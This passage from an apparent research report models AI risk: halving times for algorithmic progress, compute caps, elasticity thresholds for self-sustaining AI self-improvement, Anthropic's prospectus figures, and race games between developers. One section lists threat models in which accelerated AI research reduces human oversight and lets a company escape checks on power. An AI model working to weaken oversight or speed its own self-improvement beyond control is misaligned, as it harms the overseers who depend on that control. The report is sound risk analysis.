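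The estimated rate of algorithmic progress also depends on the performance target. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) estimated that the compute needed to classify images halved every 7.7 months for an accuracy of 60 per cent, but every 0.67 months for 88 per cent. A risk model that uses a halving time should therefore state the reference model, the compute budget and the performance target.

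### When compute and algorithms move together

Compute and algorithms have both improved steadily, so their contributions are hard to separate statistically. According to Gundlach and colleagues, the compute used for notable models has grown about 4.1-fold a year. If an old discovery becomes more valuable as compute grows, a fit based on release dates can wrongly attribute the added gains to new discoveries.

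Developers also choose how much compute and data to use after seeing how good their algorithms are. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, worked out how this distorts estimates such as those of Ho and colleagues. Suppose companies with weaker algorithms compensate by using more data. Large datasets will then go with unimpressive results, which makes data seem less useful than it is. The fitted model therefore attributes too much of the improvement to the passage of time and overstates algorithmic progress.

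The fit can also understate algorithmic progress. If the companies with the best algorithms also have the most data, it attributes some of the algorithms' effect to data. In Whitfill's simulations, true progress of 45 per cent a year was estimated at 16.5 per cent when the correlation between dataset size and unmeasured algorithm quality was +0.5, and at 93 per cent when it was −0.5. The size of the error depends on how much algorithms differ between companies, which Whitfill had to assume.

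There is some evidence that Ho and colleagues' estimate of the rate of algorithmic progress is biased upwards. The exponent β, which measures how much extra data helps, is about 0.37 in experiments that hold algorithms fixed, but about 0.04 in their estimate. Since the rate of progress is calculated by dividing by β, Whitfill's first-pass conclusion is that they overstated it about ninefold. If that applied to their whole estimate, compute needs would halve about every six years instead of every eight months. But Whitfill stresses that the two values of β could differ for many other reasons, and Ho and colleagues attribute the difference to the scale of the models in their data.

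### What a limit on compute would do

Some proposals to slow AI development would cap the size of training runs. If algorithms improve at the same rate regardless of compute, a fixed cap will become less effective each year as developers learn to do more within it. But if algorithmic gains depend on large training runs, the cap will also slow algorithmic progress and so stay effective for longer.

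Forethought uses the earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' results to compare algorithmic progress with growing and fixed training compute. It estimates that between 2017 and 2025, the compute needed for a given performance halved about every 7 months when training compute grew, and about every 13 months when training runs were held at 10^18 operations. Over five years, the faster rate would multiply what developers can do under a cap on training compute by about 380, and the slower one by about 25. Forethought concludes that such a cap would work better than people had thought, and that there is less need to restrict algorithmic research as well.

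The reverse policy, which restricts research on algorithms but lets training runs grow, looks weaker on this view. At large scale even a badly built Transformer would clearly beat an LSTM, so researchers would probably notice the advantage.

The 13-month figure is not a forecast. Almost all the progress behind it came from the one-time switch to the Transformer. Forethought also points out that if different discoveries become available at different scales, past rates are a poor guide to what researchers will find at the next scale.

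Cunningham and colleagues raise a more basic doubt in an appendix to their paper on self-improving AI. They accept that the usual formula, capability = A × T, is wrong, where A is the quality of algorithms and T is training compute. As an extreme alternative they consider

capability = min(A, T) × T

With compute (T) fixed at 10, raising algorithmic quality (A) from 5 to 10 raises capability from 50 to 100. Raising A to 1,000 leaves capability at 100, because there isn't enough compute to use the better algorithms. If capability works this way, a cap on compute would eventually stop progress.

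But developers may have found algorithms that need scale because they expected compute to keep growing, which gave them little reason to look for methods that make the most of small training runs. If a cap made small runs the only option, they might start looking. Economists use the term **directed technical change** for the way incentives affect which kinds of technology people invent. Cunningham and colleagues note that academic laboratories, which have less compute, already do some work on methods for small runs. On this reading, a cap would slow algorithmic progress at first, but the effect would fade as researchers adapted.

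The two readings lead to different causal diagrams. In the first, compute affects the size of algorithmic gains, and a cap on compute doesn't change the strength of that effect. In the second, a cap also changes what researchers work on, which weakens the effect over time. A modeller who uses the historical relationship between compute and algorithmic gains to predict what a cap would do is assuming the first reading.

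### Evidence that would separate the two readings

Cunningham and colleagues want companies to publish estimates of algorithmic efficiency at several scales. Such data are scarce. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) couldn't test for scale dependence because they had too few starting models across a wide enough range of compute. Better estimates would show how much past gains depended on scale but not why, since both readings predict that the gains needed scale.

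The two readings imply different outcomes once researchers stop expecting more compute. If algorithmic gains inherently need scale, progress at a fixed, small compute budget should stay slow. If researchers just hadn't been looking for gains at that budget, progress should speed up after a delay. One test would follow teams whose compute stopped growing, such as academic groups or companies cut off by export controls, and measure how fast their algorithms improve at that budget.

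Small models have improved quickly. Mertens and colleagues found that the compute major developers needed to reach a modest score on a broad benchmark fell 50-fold in their data. This seems to support the second reading, but a company can use a large model to teach a small one, and Mertens and colleagues list teacher models among the possible sources of a company's advantage. Under a cap on training runs, developers could not train larger teachers, so a fair test would have to exclude small models that learned from models above the cap.

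The teams would also have to be comparable. Those with little compute may differ from the leading companies in talent, data or goals, a version of the selection problem Whitfill describes. Whitfill proposes assigning compute or algorithms at random, or finding an outside event that changes a team's compute without changing the quality of its algorithms. A delayed delivery of chips might be such an event. For this question, the experiment would have to last long enough for the researchers to change direction, because a team that loses its compute for a month will probably wait for it to come back.

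## Modelling the loop between capability, revenue and compute

Unless a legal cap fixes the amount of training compute, developers decide how much to buy, and their budgets depend partly on revenue from their existing systems. A modeller who enters investment as a fixed input leaves out this feedback loop.

Treating investment as fixed does little harm to a forecast as long as investment follows its expected path, but it matters when comparing policies. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a safety rule delays a company's next system by a year. The company loses $10 billion in sales, $6 billion of which it would have spent on compute. In a model with fixed investment, the rule causes a one-year delay and has no other effect. If revenue pays for compute, the company also has less to spend on the system after that one, so the fixed-investment model underestimates how much the rule slows progress.

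### Evidence from one company's accounts

The best public evidence on the loop comes from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models and filed a prospectus in October 2026 before selling shares to the public. OpenAI has postponed its listing until 2027, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026), so it has no comparable document. The revenue figures below come from Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026), The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) and Mint's *Anthropic shares soar 21% in blockbuster debut*.

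| Period | Anthropic's revenue | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $41 million | Annual accounts |
| 2024 | $386 million | Annual accounts |
| 2025 | $4.59 billion | Annual accounts |
| First half of 2026 | $16.29 billion | Interim, normally unaudited |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $16.96 billion | Interim, normally unaudited |
| Yearly rate at 31 October 2026 | $81 billion | Recent revenue scaled up to a year, unaudited |

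US rules require an auditor to check the annual accounts in a prospectus, but a company may add unaudited interim figures.

Interim figures show that Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, up from $2.33 billion a year earlier. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) puts this spending at 55 per cent of revenue, down from 201 per cent. So a year earlier, revenue would have covered only about half of this spending, and investors had to cover the rest.

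Over that year revenue grew 14-fold and compute spending 3.8-fold. On a logarithmic scale, each 1 per cent of revenue growth went with about 0.5 per cent of growth in compute spending. That ratio doesn't measure how strongly revenue drives compute, because Anthropic also needed the compute to earn the revenue, and it has to book much of its capacity years before it knows what customers will use.

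Reported totals for these bookings vary widely. Daily Sabah reports more than $500 billion with six partners over a decade, while The Indian Express cites a newspaper tally of up to $807 billion and warns that some of the agreements are conditional. The Tech Portal reports that an amended filing in November gives a total of $895.4 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, of which $69.8 billion is due within 12 months. The $69.8 billion figure is more useful for a model of the next year or two.

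Investors are the other source of money. Anthropic's share sale and a private placement alongside it raised $107.3 billion. Investors base their funding on the revenue they expect, so compute can grow before capability does, and they can stop investing while sales are still rising. Their expectations can change quickly. *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* (2026) repeats a Reuters report that some unnamed investors had cut their valuation of the company from about $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion within a week. The article also reports, without naming a source, that Meta hopes to raise up to $95 billion in equity.

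Some of the investors are also suppliers. Google has committed to invest up to $40 billion in Anthropic, and Anthropic has committed to spend about $114.5 billion on Google's cloud computing. A modeller who adds Google's investment to Anthropic's compute spending may count the same chips twice. Anthropic's net loss of $80.7 billion for the half-year does not show how much it spent on compute, because $72.4 billion of the loss is an accounting charge that reflects the company's rising value.

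### A loop with compute held fixed

Cunningham and colleagues build their model in stages, starting with algorithms alone. Let A be algorithmic efficiency and P the pace of progress, the amount that researchers add to A each year. Existing algorithms speed up progress because researchers can build on them, but slow it down because researchers have already made the easiest discoveries. The model expresses the net effect as an **elasticity**, the percentage change in an output that follows a 1 per cent change in an input when other inputs stay fixed. e(A→P) denotes the elasticity of P with respect to A.

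If the elasticity e(A→P) is exactly 1, doubling A doubles the amount added to it each year, so A keeps growing at the same percentage rate. If the elasticity is below 1, the percentage rate falls over time. If it is above 1, the rate rises even without more researchers or compute, which Cunningham and colleagues call a self-sustaining acceleration. Economists studying industries from farming to semiconductors have found elasticities well below 1.

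The next stage adds capability, C, and with it the loop between better algorithms and more capable systems. The strength of this core loop is the product of the elasticities along it. Suppose a 1 per cent improvement in algorithms raises capability by 0.5 per cent, and each 1 per cent of capability raises the pace of progress by 0.6 per cent. The loop then returns 0.5 × 0.6, or 0.3 per cent. Because the direct effect of A on P is a separate route, the two add up, and the condition for acceleration is

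e(A→P) + e(A→C) × e(C→P) > 1

With an illustrative e(A→P) of 0.4, the total is 0.7, so progress slows down.

Crossing the threshold is hard to see at first. The table shows the factor by which algorithmic efficiency grows, assuming an initial growth rate that would triple it in a year and a constant total elasticity.

| Total elasticity | After one year | After five years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.8 | 80 |
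| 1.0 | 3.0 | 243 |
| 1.1 | 3.2 | 2,900 |

No current measure of AI progress could reliably distinguish 2.8 from 3.2. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, reaches the same conclusion with a different model. He adds that rapid progress is not evidence of self-amplification, since a large research budget can also produce it.

In the last row, efficiency becomes infinite after about nine years, which can't happen. The elasticities must fall at some point, and Cunningham and colleagues show how. Suppose training requires two processes, and AI can reduce the compute needed for only one of them. If both start out needing the same amount, even reducing one to zero only halves the total. Progress speeds up for a while and then stalls, unless AI learns to improve the other process too. Shortages of human researchers, data or compute for experiments could weaken the loop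 in the same way.

### Adding the economic loops

So far compute has stayed fixed. In the full model, capability raises output, Y, which can stand for a country's GDP or for one company's revenue. Output pays for four inputs. Training compute (T) and data (D) raise capability directly. Experimental compute (E), for trial runs, and inference compute (K), for running the AI systems that do research, raise the pace of algorithmic progress instead. Cunningham and colleagues assume that each 1 per cent of extra output buys 1 per cent more of every input. Growth then accelerates if three terms sum to more than 1:

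- core loop: e(C→P) × e(A→C) / [1 − e(A→P)]
- training compute and data: e(C→Y) × [e(T→C) + e(D→C)]
- research compute: e(A→C) × e(C→Y) × [e(E→P) + e(K→P)] / [1 − e(A→P)]

Dividing by 1 − e(A→P) accounts for algorithms building on one another. If e(A→P) is 0.4, a 1 per cent improvement leads to another 0.4 per cent, then 0.16 per cent and so on, for a total of 1/0.6, or about 1.67 per cent.

Take these illustrative values:

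| Effect | Elasticity |
|---|---|
| Algorithms on algorithmic progress, e(A→P) | 0.4 |
| Capability on algorithmic progress, e(C→P) | 0.6 |
| Algorithms on capability, e(A→C) | 0.5 |
| Capability on output, e(C→Y) | 0.4 |
| Training compute on capability, e(T→C) | 0.5 |
| Data on capability, e(D→C) | 0.1 |
| Experimental compute on algorithmic progress, e(E→P) | 0.5 |
| Inference compute on algorithmic progress, e(K→P) | 0.3 |

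The core loop contributes 0.6 × 0.5 / 0.6, or 0.50. Training compute and data contribute 0.4 × 0.6, or 0.24. Research compute contributes 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.8 / 0.6, or 0.27. The sum is 1.007, so each 1 per cent of growth in capability produces slightly more than 1 per cent of further growth, half of it through algorithms and half through purchases. If revenue had no effect on investment, only the core loop's 0.50 would remain and growth would fade.

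A one-off gift of compute speeds up progress but doesn't change any of the eight elasticities, so it doesn't affect whether progress sustains itself. A company's rule of spending more on compute whenever its systems improve can affect this, because it adds a feedback loop from capability to compute.

### Credit near the threshold

The core loop is about twice as strong as either of the others, but the acceleration depends on all three, so the core loop can't simply be given 50 per cent of the credit. Without the loop through training compute and data, the sum is 0.77, and without the one through research compute it is 0.74. Removing any of the three stops the acceleration, so the removal test gives each loop all the credit. Averaging over the orders in which the loops could be added gives each a third.

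These weights also change with the strength of the other loops. Suppose AI becomes more useful for research, so that e(C→P) rises from 0.6 to 0.96 and the core loop from 0.50 to 0.80. The sum is then 1.31, and removing either economic loop alone leaves it above 1. Each therefore has a removal weight of zero, although neither loop has changed and removing both would still stop the acceleration.

Weights for individual arrows differ again. The effect of capability on output appears in two of the terms, so cutting that arrow removes 0.51 from the original sum. The same two terms also assume that spending rises one-for-one with output. If 1 per cent more output increased each input by only 0.5 per cent, the sum would be 0.75. A cap on training compute, which sets the effect of T to zero, would reduce the original sum to 0.81, or lower if algorithmic gains depend on scale.

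Lowering e(C→Y) from 0.40 to 0.39 brings the sum below 1. A modeller who reports only whether the threshold was crossed would give that small change a decisive weight, though it would have little effect on capability over a few years. In the earlier example with compute held fixed, total elasticities of 0.99 and 1.01 lead to 210-fold and 284-fold gains after five years. Near a threshold, it's better to measure each cause's weight by its effect on the level of capability at a stated date.

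### The 15 per cent threshold

Cunningham and colleagues calibrated only the core loop because they lacked the data to calibrate the full model and considered the larger economic loops slower. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one scale. On this scale, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7.

The estimate assumes that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both been tripling every year, so that tripling the effort triples the efficiency. In past data, tripling training compute goes with a gain of about 7 points on the index, and the estimate assumes that tripling algorithmic efficiency does the same. For progress to sustain itself without more people or compute, those 7 points have to triple research productivity, a gain of roughly 15 per cent per point.

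The estimate of the actual gain is 9 per cent per point. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 together with Anthropic's first coding agent. Studies from that time didn't clearly show that AI made engineers more productive. By 2026, Anthropic staff were reporting a fourfold gain in a survey. Over 16 points, that is about 9 per cent per point, whereas the threshold would have required a nearly twelvefold gain.

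The fourfold figure is a self-assessment that Cunningham and colleagues think is very likely too high, and it comes from a survey published with a different model, Claude Mythos Preview. It also covers only people's work, while research needs compute as well. If labour is a third of the cost, as one estimate for training frontier models suggests, a fourfold gain for staff raises total research effort by only about 3 per cent per point.

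However, the 9 per cent is an average over 16 points, and recent points may have added more than early ones. If the whole fourfold gain had come with the last eight, each of those would have added about 19 per cent, which is over the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the return is rising, so the average is weak evidence about the next model.

The threshold is at least as uncertain as the estimate, because it depends on how fast algorithms have been improving, and the published figures differ. The middle column below is still based on the assumption that research effort triples each year.

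| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Productivity gain needed per point | What the gain covers |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 18% | The first stage of training, at frontier scale |
| 3-fold | 15% | The first stage of training, as used in the calibration |
| 3.5-fold | 13% | The whole development process |
| 10-fold | 7% | The whole development process |

With the tenfold figure, a return of 9 per cent would already be enough to make AI progress self-sustaining. The conclusion that it is not yet self-sustaining therefore depends on choosing one of the upper rows, and the data don't show which row is right.

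Growth in research effort is also uncertain. Each year, staff numbers at leading companies have grown two- to threefold and the world's stock of AI chips about 3.3-fold. But OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. Nobody outside the companies knows how much of their research spending goes on AI coding. The method also assumes steady progress, which would no longer hold once progress began to accelerate.

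A separate estimate of the missing number is lower. Older studies of the trade-off between training a better system and running an existing one for longer imply that the gain per point is 0.15 to 0.3 times the share of research spending that goes on inference. Reaching 15 per cent would therefore require spending about half the research budget on inference at the upper value, and more than the entire budget at the lower one. METR researchers also found some direct evidence of diminishing returns. When they paid for AI agents to speed up the training of a small language model, the gains levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run.

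### Other estimates of the threshold

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) also holds compute and human labour fixed, but it separates capability from efficiency. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much research each unit of compute yields on those tasks. If only capability improves, the same compute is spread too thinly over more tasks. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit progress. The returns to capability and efficiency therefore both have to exceed 1, and a surplus in one can't make up for a shortfall in the other.

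His central estimates are 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, but the ranges around both are wide and include values too low for acceleration. Progress accelerates in 49 per cent of his simulations. In his model, doubling the return to capability would not change whether progress accelerates, but cutting the return to efficiency by a tenth would stop the acceleration. In the model of Cunningham and colleagues, a stronger arrow anywhere in the core loop can compensate for a weaker one. Two modellers could therefore agree on every measurement, yet one could give a factor zero weight and the other a large weight, because one takes a minimum and the other a product.

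The rate of efficiency progress accounts for 45 per cent of the uncertainty in Tadepalli's result, and all the other inputs together account for 24 per cent. Acceleration occurs in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85 per cent of the fifth with the fastest. Better data on algorithmic progress would therefore do the most to narrow the range, which agrees with the table of thresholds for the rival calibration.

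Some higher estimates apply only once AI does all the research, so they are compatible with an estimate that the loop is too weak today. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, cite estimates of this kind, with returns to research of 1.2 to 1.9, where anything above 1 means acceleration. If these returns held and nothing else got in the way, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about 18 months. Chan and colleagues add that this could not happen if experiments need proportionally more compute as training runs grow, and that the evidence on this is mixed.

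All these calculations may also leave out feedback between developers. Burtsev shows that a group of developers can cross the threshold together when none would alone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each 1 per cent improvement at either of two companies leads to a further 0.7 per cent at that company and 0.4 per cent at the other, which copies its methods. Neither company's loop is self-sustaining alone, but a 1 per cent improvement at both leads to a further 1.1 per cent at each, so the combined loop is. A survey of one company's engineers would miss the 0.4 per cent that passes between the companies.

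### Epoch's GATE model

*GATE* (2025), from the research organisation Epoch AI, models the flow of money in more detail, using three modules. The first turns investment in chips, data centres and research into effective compute. The second turns effective compute into automation, covering the range of tasks AI can do and the number of digital workers available to do them. The third turns automation into economic output, part of which goes back into AI.

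In GATE, a benevolent planner divides resources between consumption and investment in compute, research and other capital to maximise the value of consumption over time. In the standard version, the planner knows the future and can build data centres well before the automation that will pay for them. Investing ahead of returns in this way is closer to how investors behaved towards Anthropic than a rule under which companies spend only what they earn. An optional setting makes the planner unsure how much compute is needed for automation, which Epoch expects to reduce investment.

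The model also includes delays that weaken the loop. Chip factories and power supplies take time to expand, so each additional unit of compute costs more the faster the economy adds to its stock. An extra dollar of output therefore buys less compute in a boom than the one-for-one assumption implies. Chips also wear out quickly, and better hardware helps only with new purchases, while better software makes every existing chip more useful.

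Epoch uses a single planner to avoid arbitrary choices about market structure, so its model contains no race between rivals. A user could represent a regulation by adding a cost or a tax, and Epoch suggests extending the model to taxes, subsidies and labour rules, but none of the three modules includes a regulator who reacts to danger. The model simulates economic variables, such as output, consumption, investment and automation, but not the probability of catastrophe. Its planner therefore has no reason to give up consumption for safety, unlike the planner in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's growth models.

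Competition and regulation have no weight in GATE because Epoch left them out, so the model shouldn't be cited as evidence that they don't matter. A risk model can still use GATE's path of compute and automation, but the modeller then has to check that nothing added to the risk model, such as a licensing law, would have changed that path.

### From acceleration to risk

To account for faster AI progress in a risk estimate, a modeller needs to know which capabilities improve faster, what harm they make possible, and whether protection keeps pace. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that a feedback loop doesn't imply runaway growth, since energy, data, experiments and human decisions can all limit it.

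The capabilities that drive the loop may not be the dangerous ones. Cunningham and colleagues separate narrow capability, which helps improve algorithms, from broad capability, which affects the economy. They think acceleration is more likely to come first in tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as programming and mathematics. That could quickly raise the risk of cyberattacks without much changing the risk from biological weapons.

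Chan and colleagues describe three ways an acceleration could increase the danger. Society would have less time to adapt, people would understand and oversee less of the research, and one company or state could gain enough of a lead to escape the usual checks on power. Time to adapt matters most where defence depends on slow physical work. AI might speed up the design of viruses and vaccines equally, but people would still have to manufacture and deliver each dose of vaccine, while a virus spreads by itself. Anthropic's prospectus lists a similar risk to its business, that the company's use of AI in research may advance capabilities faster than safeguards.

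Faster progress can also reduce risk. **State risk** builds up with time spent at a given level of capability, and **step risk** comes with each advance. Moving quickly through a dangerous period reduces state risk, but it may increase step risk if safeguards aren't ready.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten advances lie ahead. Each carries a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe if its safeguards are ready and 5 per cent if they aren't. Developers need a year to prepare the safeguards for each advance. The background hazard is 0.02 per year.

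| Pace of the ten advances | Safeguards | Chance of catastrophe by the tenth advance |
|---|---|---|
| Ten years | Ready for all ten | 26% |
| Two years | Ready for two | 38% |
| Two years | Ready for all ten, because AI speeds up safety work too | 13% |

The same acceleration either raises the risk by 12 percentage points or halves it. The comparison would change again over a fixed ten-year period, because the faster world would spend another eight years at the highest level of capability.

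Tadepalli's 49 per cent is the share of simulations in which progress accelerates. It is not tied to a date, and the model does not include harm. Using it as the probability of the two-year path in this example would give an overall risk of 32 per cent if safeguards lag behind and 20 per cent if they keep up.

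## Modelling competition between developers

How quickly and carefully a company develops AI depends partly on what it expects its rivals to do. A modeller can enter this race pressure as a score, such as 7 out of 10, but a score doesn't show what would raise or lower the pressure. Alternatively, the modeller can specify what each developer stands to gain or lose, what it knows and which rules bind it, and then calculate how the developers will behave. The usual solution is an **equilibrium**, a set of choices in which no developer would gain by changing only its own choice.

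Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, give a simple version of the view they oppose. Two developers each get a payoff of 3 if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and get 2, although both would prefer 3. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Only the ranking of the payoffs matters in this model, so it can't show how dangerous the race is.

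### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) adds the risk of disaster to a model of competing AI developers. Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and then chooses a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s builds the AI first. Its project succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

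If a team wins without causing a disaster, it gets a payoff of 1 and the other teams get 1 − e, where e is their **enmity** towards the winner. If there is a disaster, every team gets 0. At e = 0 teams don't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for them as a disaster.

Suppose every team knows every capability, the leader is 0.3 ahead of the next team, and enmity is 0.6. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5, the second team can overtake only by cutting its own safety below 0.2, which would give it an expected payoff of just under 0.2. Letting the leader win gives it 0.4 × 0.5, which is also 0.2, so it has no reason to overtake. If the leader chose 0.6 instead, the second team could win with a safety level just under 0.3, which beats the 0.24 it would get from losing. The leader therefore stops at 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. In general, with Δ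 for the lead,

s = Δ / e, up to a maximum of 1

A lead of 0.1 would give a safety level of only 0.17. Halving the enmity to 0.3 would make the original race completely safe.

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know less. The table uses their formulas with an enmity of 1 and a μ of 2.

| What each team knows | Disaster risk, two teams | Disaster risk, five teams |
|---|---|---|
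| No team's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

More information raises the risk here because teams learn when a race is close. With two teams and no information, a team that cuts its safety by 0.01 raises its chance of winning by 0.005. It also adds 0.01 to the chance of disaster in the half of cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss cancel, so complete safety is an equilibrium. When capabilities are public, the lead is less than 1 in three quarters of races, and the leader cuts its precautions in all of those. The other races don't offset this because they were already completely safe.

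How much information matters depends on the number of teams. Going from no information to full information adds 42 percentage points to the risk with two teams, but only 7 with five. The ranking of information levels by risk can also change. With two teams, an enmity of 0.2 and a μ of 0.3, the risk is 25 per cent if teams know nothing, 83 per cent if they know only their own capability, and 52 per cent if they know everything.

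Rules can change the payoffs. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) extends the model to include a pledge by AI firms to donate part of any extremely large profits to good causes. The pledge lowers the effective enmity because losing matters less when the winner keeps less. Suppose the winner in the first example has to donate half its profits. Suppose also that the firms value winning and keeping everything at 1, and would value a project whose profits all went to those causes at 0.8. Enmity then falls from 0.6 to 0.33, the leader's safety level rises from 0.5 to 0.9, and the risk of disaster falls from 50 to 10 per cent.

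The pledge works only if the firms believe the winner will pay, and a firm with very powerful AI might be able to obstruct the courts. The pledge is an institution that works by reducing race pressure, so a modeller who scored institutions and race pressure separately would miss its effect.

### Splitting race pressure into parts

A payoff-based model can also show where competitive pressure comes from. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three labs that each choose a constant share of compute for capability research. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three. Arriving early improves a lab's chance of winning a commercial prize, so a lab that is a year ahead of two level rivals wins 55 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if all three are level.

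In this model, race pressure comes from the labs' desire for the prize and from each lab ignoring the harm a catastrophe would do to the other two. Gan calculated the probability of catastrophe with and without each source.

| | Each lab ignores the others' losses | Each lab counts the others' losses |
|---|---|---|
| Speed helps a lab win the prize | 75% | 33% |
| Speed doesn't help | 12% | 6% |

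Removing the contest for the prize before the other cause lowers the risk by 63 of the possible 69 points, or 91 per cent. Removing it after the other cause lowers the risk by 27 points, or 39 per cent. The contest's Shapley value is the average of the two, 65 per cent. As in the earlier table for compute and institutions, most of the risk arises only when both causes are present, because a lab that counts only a third of the losses gives three times as much relative weight to every private gain from speed, including the prize.

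The percentages are illustrative. The 75 per cent comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, and Gan set the strength of the contest so that the labs would race at the speed the scenario assumes. The model therefore can't test whether the contest is that strong. If it were half as strong, the risk from racing would be 49 per cent.

### Developers that can respond to each other

In the models so far, each developer chooses once and cannot react if a rival slows down. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let two firms choose a speed from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing) and change it at any time. They asked when profit-seeking firms would slow down without government intervention. The paper came out in September 2026, when the heads of several AI companies were backing calls for slower development.

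A safety threshold, which could represent the state of alignment research, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. The firms face no risk of disaster while the more capable one is at or below the threshold. Above it, they face a risk that can grow with the gap, and a disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Each unit of a firm's own capability raises its profits at a proportional rate α, and each unit of its rival's capability lowers them at a smaller rate β, so if both firms advance together, their profits grow at α − β per unit.

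Suppose the firms start level with each other and with the threshold. If they pace themselves, moving together at speed g, they face no hazard. With a discount rate of r, and measured in units of initial yearly profit, each firm's payoff is

pacing: 1 / [r − g(α − β)]

If both race forever, profits grow faster but may end at any time:

racing: 1 / [r + h − (α − β)]

Here h is the effective hazard, the constant hazard that would make racing worth as much to the firms as the actual hazard does. Comparing the two payoffs shows that joint pacing pays at least as much as joint racing if

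h ≥ (1 − g)(α − β)

The left-hand side is the danger from racing, and the right-hand side is the extra profit growth. If α − β is 0.2, the threshold for h is 0.10 when g is 0.5 and 0.05 when g is 0.75. Faster safety progress lowers the threshold because firms that pace themselves then give up less growth.

This condition says which outcome the firms would prefer if they could choose together. It doesn't say what they will do, which depends on whether either could gain by departing alone. Fudenberg and Koh derive two separate cut-offs for that:

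- Pacing is an equilibrium if h is at least (1 − g)(α − β). This is the same number as in the payoff comparison, because a firm that breaks away expects its rival to race too, and so gives up joint pacing for joint racing.
- Racing is an equilibrium if h is no more than (1 − g)α. If a leader slows down while its rival keeps racing, it loses the growth in its own profits and gets nothing back from a slower rival, so β drops out. Only a larger hazard makes slowing down worthwhile.

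The table uses illustrative values of 0.5 for α and 0.3 for β.

| Speed of safety progress | Only racing | Racing and pacing | Only pacing |
|---|---|---|---|
| g = 0.5 | h below 0.10 | h from 0.10 to 0.25 | h above 0.25 |
| g = 0.75 | h below 0.05 | h from 0.05 to 0.125 | h above 0.125 |

The middle region is (1 − g)β wide, so it is wider when each firm's progress does more damage to the other's profits. The column headings cover only these two patterns of behaviour, but strategies that depend on the whole history of play can produce others, such as taking turns to develop.

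Suppose g is 0.5, the hazard above the threshold is a constant 0.15 per year, and r is 0.3. Each firm gets 5 if both pace and 4 if both race. A firm that raced against a rival that never reacted would get 10, and a firm that paced while its rival raced would get 2. These four payoffs have the same ranking as in the prisoner's dilemma, yet pacing can last because the rival would react if a firm started racing. That firm would then get about 4 instead of 10, and 4 is less than the 5 it gets when both pace.

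The same logic can keep a race going. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, where both patterns are equilibria, a leader considers slowing down until its rival catches up and then racing again. If the rival races throughout, this plan gives the leader a payoff of 0.3396, slightly less than the 0.3448 from racing immediately. If the rival would also slow down after catching up, the leader does better by slowing down.

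The firms also cannot pace themselves if they start too far above the threshold, because they would lose too much by waiting for safety to catch up. In the numerical example, the limit is about half a year's worth of full-speed development. Two racing firms would pass it after roughly a year, and after that they would keep racing even if each trusted the other.

### What two equilibria mean for weights

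Fudenberg and Koh don't discuss causal weights, but their result bears on them. In the example with a hazard of 0.15, the chance of disaster over five years is 53 per cent if the firms race and zero if they pace. (It is exactly zero only because the model has no danger at or below the threshold.) The available technology, the profits and the hazard are the same in both cases, so the whole difference comes from what each firm expects the other to do.

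A risk model whose only inputs are compute and payoffs therefore cannot produce a single risk figure here. The modeller also has to add a probability for each equilibrium. If the chance of racing is 60 per cent, the risk is 32 per cent. A norm of matching a rival's restraint could make each firm more confident that the other will slow down. If this cut the chance of racing to 30 per cent, the risk would fall to 16 per cent without any fines or inspectors.

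That norm would have no effect outside the middle region. With a hazard of 0.05, firms race even if they have promised to pace, and with a hazard of 0.30, they have reason to pace without a promise. An estimate of how much norms matter in one industry may therefore not apply to another, even if firms in both care equally about their reputations.

The hazard itself can have a negative weight, because a greater hazard can deter the firms from racing and so lower the overall risk. At a hazard of 0.09 the firms race, and the five-year risk is 36 per cent. At 0.26 racing is no longer an equilibrium, and the risk is zero if they pace instead.

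An institution can also remove the racing equilibrium by changing the inputs. If public funding raised g from 0.5 to 0.75, the upper cut-off would fall from 0.25 to 0.125, below the hazard of 0.15. Racing from the threshold would no longer be an equilibrium, so the firms would not need a norm to avoid it. However, Fudenberg and Koh find that when the hazard starts at zero and rises steadily with the gap, the racing equilibrium can persist even if safety progress is close to the maximum development speed.

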